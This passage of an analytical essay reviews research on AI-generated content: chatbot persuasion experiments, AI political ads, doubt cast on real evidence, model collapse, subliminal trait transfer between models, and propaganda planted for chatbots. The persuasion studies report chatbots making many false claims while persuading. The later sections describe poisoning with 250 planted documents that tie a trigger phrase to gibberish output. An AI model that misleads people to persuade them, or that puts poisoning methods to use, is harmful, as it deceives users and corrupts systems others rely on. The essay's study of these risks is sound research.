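A separate complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is doing now. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They count misinformation among the immediate harms, along with bias and job losses.

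The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

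The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risks. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

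In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their results do not rule out a small effect on how serious people think present harms are.

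The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Worrying about one risk need not make a person worry less about another, but money a ministry spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented present harms less visible.

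These results do not settle another worry about distraction. Simon and Altay fear that concern about AI and elections draws attention away from older threats to democracy, such as restrictions on voting, pressure on election officials and attacks on the press. Alarm could also lead governments to pass broad laws that restrict legitimate speech, and voters who constantly hear that AI is manipulating elections might stop trusting honest results. But Simon and Altay expect these effects to be small, and they accept that underreacting to AI might do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

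*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to the *Nature* editorial and similar dismissals, asks why people can't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. For slop, the most important connection is that a harm normally too small to notice may matter in an emergency.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news agency's verification desk can check 50 claims a day and normally receives 30. Slop adds another 10. The desk can still check them all, so a study of ordinary weeks would find that slop did no harm to its coverage. Then a border clash raises the 30 claims to 45. The desk could have checked all of those, but the 10 from slop bring the total to 55, so five go unchecked.

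Experienced editors would probably ignore the slop once the fighting started, which would let the desk cope. That would be easy with fake celebrity news or miracle diets. It would be much harder if the slop were about the fighting itself, as many of the false pictures were in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, because staff would have to check a picture before they knew whether they could ignore it.

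## Whether AI content changes beliefs or destroys trust in true evidence

AI-generated content can persuade people of something false, or make them so suspicious that they reject something true. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) calls these failures credulity and cynicism. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, someone who believes nothing online won't be fooled by a fake video, but will also ignore a real flood warning.

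### Text and images

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, pooled the results of experiments on AI-generated misinformation. Its meta-analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*.

People have become more sceptical of AI-made images and video over the years, but more recent studies find that they rate AI-written text as more accurate and credible. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, say in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that people now often find false AI-written text more believable than true information. They think crude fakes, such as pictures of people with seven fingers, taught the public to be wary of images.

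Some people still fall for fake video, including people who should know better. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated clip of missiles falling on Tel Aviv.

The most reliable countermeasure in the meta-analysis is to give people corrective information before they see the falsehood, such as a short explanation of how AI systems make mistakes. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, which means the typical person who received the information would find a false item less credible than about 57% to 67% of people who had not. Labels had a modest effect on average, but the effect varied widely with their wording, design and timing, and a bad label could backfire.

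Most of the experiments took place under controlled conditions in the United States and Western Europe. They measured how credible people found an item, but finding an item credible is only a first step towards changing what one believes about the world. Any drop in the credibility of fake images is good news only if real images have not lost credibility too.

### Persuasion by chatbot

The largest persuasion experiments have tested chatbots, which can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

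A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group. The first experiment used an earlier version, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained at a follow-up a month later.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. The further training that developers use to shape a model's responses made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

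They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need the newest or largest model. Giving models personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which supports the sceptics' view that tailoring messages achieves little.

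Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but a larger share of their claims was wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of settings, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, which is six or seven false claims. The average conversation had fewer than 6 checkable claims, with 16% wrong, which is about one false claim.

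The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a campaign that aims only to persuade could spread many falsehoods without anyone having decided to lie.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

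| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI models' advantage came from how much they could write and how quickly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model started its reply in under a second and wrote 294. When the researchers held the models to human length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters. This is some evidence that models that write faster are more persuasive, but the researchers changed length and pace together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Current models also write faster than anyone can read, so extra speed would probably add little.

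Participants were very bad at noticing errors. Those who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were about as likely as the others to think their partner had lied or made things up.

The effects had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

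Getting people to act may be a different skill from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

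That last finding is relevant to catastrophe because a riot or a bank run can start without anyone changing their beliefs, if people who are already angry or worried act on those feelings. But signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, so it is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could start a riot.

### Why a feed is different

Participants in these experiments were paid to take part. Someone scrolling through a feed can leave after a second, and most people will not spend ten minutes arguing about tax policy with an unfamiliar chatbot. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk to its chatbot and 2% accept. If the chatbot moves those who accept by 13 points each, average opinion among the million shifts by about a quarter of a point. If only 1.9 of those 13 points remain after some months, the average shift is 0.04 points.

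AI slop usually consists of articles, pictures and clips, so fixed messages are a better guide to its effect than conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points. That is still a large effect, but participants had agreed to read the message. In a feed, they might have scrolled past it or seen the opposite argument right after.

The experiments also mostly tested political opinions, such as whether the government should adopt a policy. People tend to change their minds more easily about matters of fact. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which chatbots led some people to adopt conspiracy theories and others to give them up, so chatbots could spread falsehoods or correct them.

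Getting people's attention could become less of an obstacle. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Political campaigns are also experimenting with AI text conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If people discussed the same subject with a biased assistant every week, the effects might add up instead of fading, but nobody has tested this properly.

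### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large trial of AI-made political advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting such ads as in the 2024 elections, and that about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The increase is so large because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000. The $187 million spent in 2026 is little more than 1% of what candidates, parties and other groups spent on the 2024 elections.

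By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). At least 29 states had laws that banned or restricted AI in campaign ads (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*).

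James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad that showed him in a dress, singing a *Sound of Music* parody about transgender children. Viewers watched it millions of times. Talarico replied with an ad in which he walked among television sets playing the attacks, and he labelled another ad "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

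Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) concludes from these results that the ads didn't work, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. That conclusion may well be right, and it agrees with decades of research on political advertising, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of the ads' effect on votes. Talarico might have won by more without them, or the ads might have helped him by annoying people. Because nearly all the ads came from one side, comparing results across districts wouldn't separate their effect from the national swing against Republicans. A proper test would show the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

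The midterms make it less likely that AI-made ads can easily swing elections. If they could, $187 million of them should have produced at least some surprising Republican victories. Like earlier elections, the midterms provide much less evidence about the effect of fakes in an emergency.

### Dismissing real evidence

A politician caught on tape can claim that the real recording is AI-generated. In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get from such claims.

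In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno described political scandals to more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a written report as misinformation had more support than those who did not respond. Dismissing a video this way made little difference. But the experiments took place before AI could produce convincing video cheaply, so viewers today might be more willing to believe that a video is fake.

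*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, July 2026) collects cases from recent wars. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities said about 170 people had died, including at least 110 schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was real.

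The accusation that something real is AI-made can come from any side, and the accuser may sincerely believe it. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation, and he spent hours trying to prove that he was real. His accusers cited the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, but such text is common on cheap textiles.

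People can also plant a fake so that others will doubt the truth. In April 2024 someone altered a photograph of an injured man at a Gaza hospital to give him a third leg, and others circulated it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Even a fake made by someone who wants to publicise a real crime can have this effect. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the government's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but once fact-checkers exposed the image, the Iranian government had a new reason to call other evidence of the killings fake.

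Alimardani and Rigot argue that such falsehoods succeed if they create a period of doubt, because the first impression lasts after the correction. Their cases make this plausible but don't measure the effect. They chose cases in which people had cast doubt on real evidence, so we can't tell how often that happens or how many people believe the denials. Much of the distrust also has older causes, since Iranians had heard their government lie for decades before AI could generate images.

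The example closest to a catastrophe comes from Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025. Israel warned residents of parts of Tehran to leave, sometimes in the middle of the night and with vague descriptions of the area. Fake emergency alerts, some AI-generated, circulated at the same time, and many people could not tell whether a warning was real. Ignoring a real warning in that situation can be as deadly as believing a fake one. However, the vague warnings and a communications blackout would have caused confusion even without AI.

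### When doubting everything is rational

Ferrara thinks that, as fakes become common, people may reasonably discount all digital evidence because checking it takes effort.

Take an editor who receives convincing videos from strangers. Publishing a real one is worth 1 point to her, and publishing a fake costs her 9. If a share *q* of the videos is fake, publishing one without checking is worth on average

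(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9

When 1% of videos are fake, publishing without checking earns her 0.9 points on average, so she should usually publish. When 40% are fake, it loses her 3 points on average, so she has to check. If a check is always right and deducts 0.3 points, she still gains 0.3 points on average. But if it deducts 0.7 points, she loses 0.1 points on average, and she does best to ignore every video, including the 60% that are real.

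Ferrara calls the extra work of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax". Honest people have to do this work too, since a witness with a real video now needs more to convince anyone. Loth and colleagues describe the extreme case as a market failure, in which checking costs so much more than faking that trust no longer makes economic sense.

The weak point in this argument is the word "all", because the share of fakes depends on where a video comes from. If 40% of videos from strangers are fake, the editor has good reason to distrust videos from strangers, but the share among videos from a careful news agency might still be far below 1%. She would then do best to rely more on the agency.

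Ferrara answers that AI can forge sources as well as content. A fake witness can have accounts on several platforms, a consistent history and convincing documents, and can answer questions. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, who were in fact fabricated, and then transferred large sums to fraudsters. Such forgery is a serious problem for anyone who relies on recognising a face or a voice, but less so for someone who can telephone the colleague on a known number or type in a newspaper's address.

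People with true evidence but no reputation lose the most when trust in evidence falls. During Iran's crackdown in January 2026, witnesses photographed blood on a pavement in Shiraz without showing the surrounding street, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. They also could not safely give their names. Even a well-informed editor might reasonably reject such a picture.

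### Trust in real news

Few experiments have tested whether fakes make people doubt real news. In an early one, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed deepfakes of Barack Obama to a sample of British adults. The videos were more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertain participants reported less trust in news on social media. The study measured trust immediately afterwards, so it cannot show whether the doubt lasted.

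In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested a common remedy by showing some participants videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create either political disinformation or art. Those who watched were more likely to call online news false, but they were no better at telling true stories from false ones.

The damage from such suspicion depends on how much of the news is false. A reader who believes 90% of true stories and 50% of false ones will misjudge about 10 stories out of 100 if 99 of them are true. If she becomes five percentage points less likely to believe any story, true or false, she will misjudge about 15. But if half the stories are false, she misjudges 30 either way, and if most are false, the extra suspicion makes her more accurate. General suspicion is therefore harmful in ordinary times, but it may be sensible when reading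 a feed full of war footage.

Labelling AI-generated content could also reduce trust in honest writers without protecting readers from deception. Loth and colleagues worry that labels could add to the general distrust Ferrara predicts, citing research by Nakano and others which found that people generally trust an author less after learning that the author used AI. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

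*Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content. This does not show that they reject true reports, because people who doubt their ability to spot fakes may check more carefully or turn to a newspaper.

A German experiment suggests that when fakes are common, a news source that checks its facts becomes more valuable, even to readers who have come to trust it less. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers said they trusted the news less, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet they visited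 its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and after five months they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

This is the best evidence against Ferrara's prediction, because it records what people did over several months. But the participants already read a respected newspaper in a country with a free press. Someone who has never trusted a newspaper has no trusted source to return to. In Tehran in June 2025, people had reason to distrust both their own government and the one bombing them.

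### Which effect matters more for catastrophe

The evidence that AI can change beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it destroys trust. The evidence on beliefs comes from randomised experiments with tens of thousands of people, with similar results across models and topics. Researchers have also measured how long the effects last. The evidence on trust consists of a few experiments, mostly in rich democracies, and some wartime cases.

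But a loss of trust would probably matter more than false beliefs for the risk-factor version of the claim. In a pandemic or after an attack, officials need people to believe true and unwelcome information quickly. General distrust affects more decisions than a single false belief does, because it extends to every warning, including those about dangers that nobody has lied about. It can also arise without propaganda, since ordinary slop and well-meant lessons about deepfakes could both contribute to it.

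In the direct version of the risk, where one fake sets off a war or a panic, false belief matters more than lost trust in true evidence. Persuasion looks weak over ten months because its effects fade, but that hardly lowers the risk if a leader has ten minutes to decide. Experiments on members of the public are also weak evidence of how such a leader would react.

The accumulative version depends on whether people's distrust keeps growing or leads them back to reliable sources. The German results give some reason to expect that it leads them back where such sources exist. Emergency agencies could collect better evidence by recording how many people follow evacuation orders and asking those who stayed whether they thought the warning was fake.

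## Whether AI-generated text degrades later models and shared knowledge

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and AI now writes or edits a growing share of that text. If each new model picked up the mistakes of earlier ones, the damage could build up even if no reader believed a false article. Model collapse is the best-known form of this worry. But even if models don't get worse overall, AI text could pass hidden traits from one model to another, carry propaganda into chatbots' answers, or discourage people from writing down what they know.

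### How repeated copying loses variety

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve rather than a language model. Suppose adult heights in a country follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A statistician measures 100 people and fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes those measurements most probable. She then discards the measurements, draws 100 simulated heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats.

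Each round tends to lose a little variety. Maximum likelihood measures how far the 100 heights lie from their own average, and they lie slightly closer to it than to the true average. The method therefore slightly underestimates the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. On average,

new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. A curve with that variance has a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres. On that curve, about one person in three million is at least 30 centimetres taller than average, compared with about one in 740 at the start. The average also drifts, typically by around 8 centimetres, because there are no new measurements to correct it.

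When estimating variance from 100 samples, a common correction is to divide by 99 instead of 100, which stops the expected variance from shrinking. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) uses this correction and shows that each run still eventually collapses. A few runs whose variance happens to grow keep the average up, but about half the runs fall below 36% of the original variance within 100 rounds.

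Collapse is slow when samples are large. With a million people per round, maximum likelihood would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance in 100 rounds. Common words disappear more slowly than rare ones. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that appears *m* times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−*m*/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds. A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds, but for one that appears ten times the formula guarantees only about a 10% chance. Once a word disappears, no later model in the chain can recover it.

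Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They proved that the bell-curve process ends in collapse, and they tested a chain of small language models. They trained the first on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the passages, trained the next model on those continuations, and so on.

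Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the later models predicted real text less well. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model trained on generated text produced a reference to a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. But when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every round, performance fell only slightly.

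### When new data join the old

Developers can still use older web data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when AI output is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

They found an exact answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *c* be the expected error of the first model, which learns only from real data. Earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that, if each round's output replaces the previous data,

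error after *n* rounds = *c* × *n*

If the data accumulate, the formula becomes

error after *n* rounds = *c* × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, replacement multiplies the error by 100, while accumulation multiplies it by about 1.6. By then the newest batch is only a hundredth of the data, so its noise barely moves the fitted line. The calculation assumes that nobody adds real data after the first round, which is a harsher condition than on the actual web.

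Experiments with small language models gave a similar result. The models got worse each round when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but not when the stories accumulated. (The "original" stories were also AI-generated, by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.) Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major ways but seemed to lose details such as glasses. A model can therefore avoid runaway error and still lose uncommon features.

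Accumulation is not guaranteed to prevent collapse in every kind of model, either. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that it does so only under certain mathematical conditions.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers often disagree about model collapse because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some definitions include any increase in error, while others require error to grow without limit. Still others are based on vanishing variety, lost rare cases or invented data.

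These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

The distinction also helps reconcile newer papers that seem to conflict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of AI-generated training data can cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, models could improve every year and still count as collapsed if they would have improved significantly more on human text.

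Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep the old text, add new data and filter it better. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Some of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so their view is not an independent check on it. Still, they seem right in their main criticism of the early experiments, that nobody trains commercial models by discarding all human text.

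### Recent models trained on AI text

Newer experiments mostly support the view that including some human data greatly limits the damage. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) trained chains of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for seven generations beyond the first. Damage levelled off when each generation received some fresh human text and kept growing when it received none. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, which are often used for images, stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh.

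Developers also train models on AI text deliberately, and it can help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When data was plentiful, models reached the same text-prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times faster with a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones than with ordinary pages alone.

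The kind of AI text mattered a lot. Models trained only on AI-written "textbooks" did notably worse than those trained on ordinary web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat ordinary text, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. They tested only one round of training, so they could not see errors build up over generations.

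*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by training models entirely on AI-generated text. The models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, performed competitively with open models of similar size. But the developers had generated that text from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, so people had supplied and checked many of the facts. That makes it very different from text scraped from content farms.

The most advanced models also kept improving while AI text spread across the web, and became much better at mathematics and programming. By 2026, many employees of AI companies worried that progress was too fast. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless.

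Models' continued improvement is only weak evidence that AI text does no harm, because they might have improved even more without it. Much of the progress also comes from training on problems with checkable answers, and those gains could hide losses elsewhere. A fair test would be to train two large models that differ only in whether their web data include AI text, and compare them on obscure facts and uncommon languages as well as the usual benchmarks.

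### Hidden traits in training text

A model can also learn something unwanted from AI text that looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student often came to favour the same animal.

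Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computing power by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In their tests, the trait passed to the student most strongly with medium-sized add-ons, and not at all when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

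Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) challenged part of this in November, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, separately for each size of add-on, the peak at medium sizes disappeared and the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

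Limiting how much the model changed in other ways had the same effect as using a smaller LoRA add-on, so LoRA is not the whole explanation. A larger number of distinct examples also strengthened the transfer, though training the whole model required orders of magnitude more of them. This matters because the web supplies far more text than any of these experiments. But the web also mixes the output of many models with human writing, so different models' quirks might cancel out.

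Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur when teacher and student start from different models, but that the effect is much weaker than when they start from the same one. Researchers had first thought that the starting model had to be the same. Tang and colleagues compared each student's chance of naming the target animal with that of control students, who had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

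| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The models in the table are small, and most have 160 million parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two families of larger models, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats chose the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The two results are compatible if transfer between different models is possible but usually too weak to notice. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for any students that stood out,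 which makes a weak effect easier to find.

Ordinary prose may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. Student models from other families picked up the preference when trained on the answers, even after filters had removed every answer that seemed to mention the country. Later work found that the remaining text still contained faint hints of the preference, which human readers and AI judges could often spot.

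Traits can also show up in unexpected places. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that training on number lists shifted how a model represented unrelated images. A tendency to deceive, unlike a fondness for cats, would be harmful, and a filter that looks only at the meaning of a text could miss it. The greatest risk is probably inside AI companies, where developers train new models directly on the output of closely related ones. Slop from thousands of unrelated sites transmits traits much less efficiently.

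### Text planted for chatbots

Propagandists can also try to influence AI models deliberately. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Russian material in dozens of languages and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant to be collected as AI training data and found by chatbots that search the web for answers.

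In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. It tested 15 claims, using questions that ranged from neutral to deliberately misleading. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of their answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, often with a warning that the source was doubtful.

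The citations mostly appeared when the question was obscure and reputable outlets had written little about it. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in good reporting explain the results better than successful manipulation does. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist who knows where the gaps are can fill them. A new crisis also creates gaps, since false stories can appear hours before reliable ones.

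Planting text in training data is harder, since developers filter what they collect, but a little can get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' web crawlers in a maze of junk pages. One nonsense page, including a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", turned up in FineWeb, a public training collection. FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of the maze pages that had reached the web archive. A language check rated the nonsense page as English with 98.5% confidence, because it tests which language a text is in, not whether the text makes sense.

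A small amount of planted text can be enough for some attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that 250 planted documents could make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and that models with 13 billion parameters required no more documents than models with 600 million. Training a model to state a false claim as fact is a different task, because the false documents have to compete with true ones on the same subject. There may be millions of true documents about a well-covered event, but none about an obscure laboratory or a minor border post.

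Chatbots that search the web are exposed more quickly, since they can quote a page minutes after it appears. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) tested this danger by gradually adding AI-generated documents to the search results for 1,000 questions. Even before this, an AI judge rated only about 52% of the original top-ranked Google results as correct against the reference answers.

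### Archives that people and AI write together

Model collapse concerns what AI learns from people, but people also learn from what AI writes. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, built a mathematical model of both. It follows an archive such as Wikipedia through five quantities: the archive's size, its quality, the skill of AI models, the skill of people, and how often people ask AI for help. The equation for the archive's size is

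growth = human additions + AI additions that pass moderation − items that become obsolete

Skilled people write more and ask AI less. AI learns from the shared archive and users' feedback, while people learn from the archive and AI. If poor AI text enters the archive, both people and models learn from worse material, their own contributions suffer, and people ask AI for more help. In the simulations, this loop can lead to steady growth or collapse, depending on the settings.

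| Scenario | Human rate of adding | AI rate of adding | People learn faster from | Accuracy at which half of AI text is admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy growth | 0.5 | 0.05 | The archive | 0.5 | Archive and human skill grow, with a small loss of quality |
| AI writes most | 0.05 | 0.5 | The archive | 0.5 | Quality and AI skill fall, human skill stalls |
| AI writes and teaches most | 0.05 | 0.5 | AI | 0.5 | Quality, AI skill and human skill all decline |
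| Stricter moderation | 0.25 | 0.3 | AI | 0.8 | Quality levels off, human and AI skill improve |
| Much more learning from user feedback | 0.05 | 0.5 | AI | 0.5 | AI improves while quality falls |

The tipping point comes when AI dominates both writing and teaching. Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that stricter moderation can prevent the collapse. It probably helps, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because people also add material five times as fast in the stricter scenario as in the collapse scenario.

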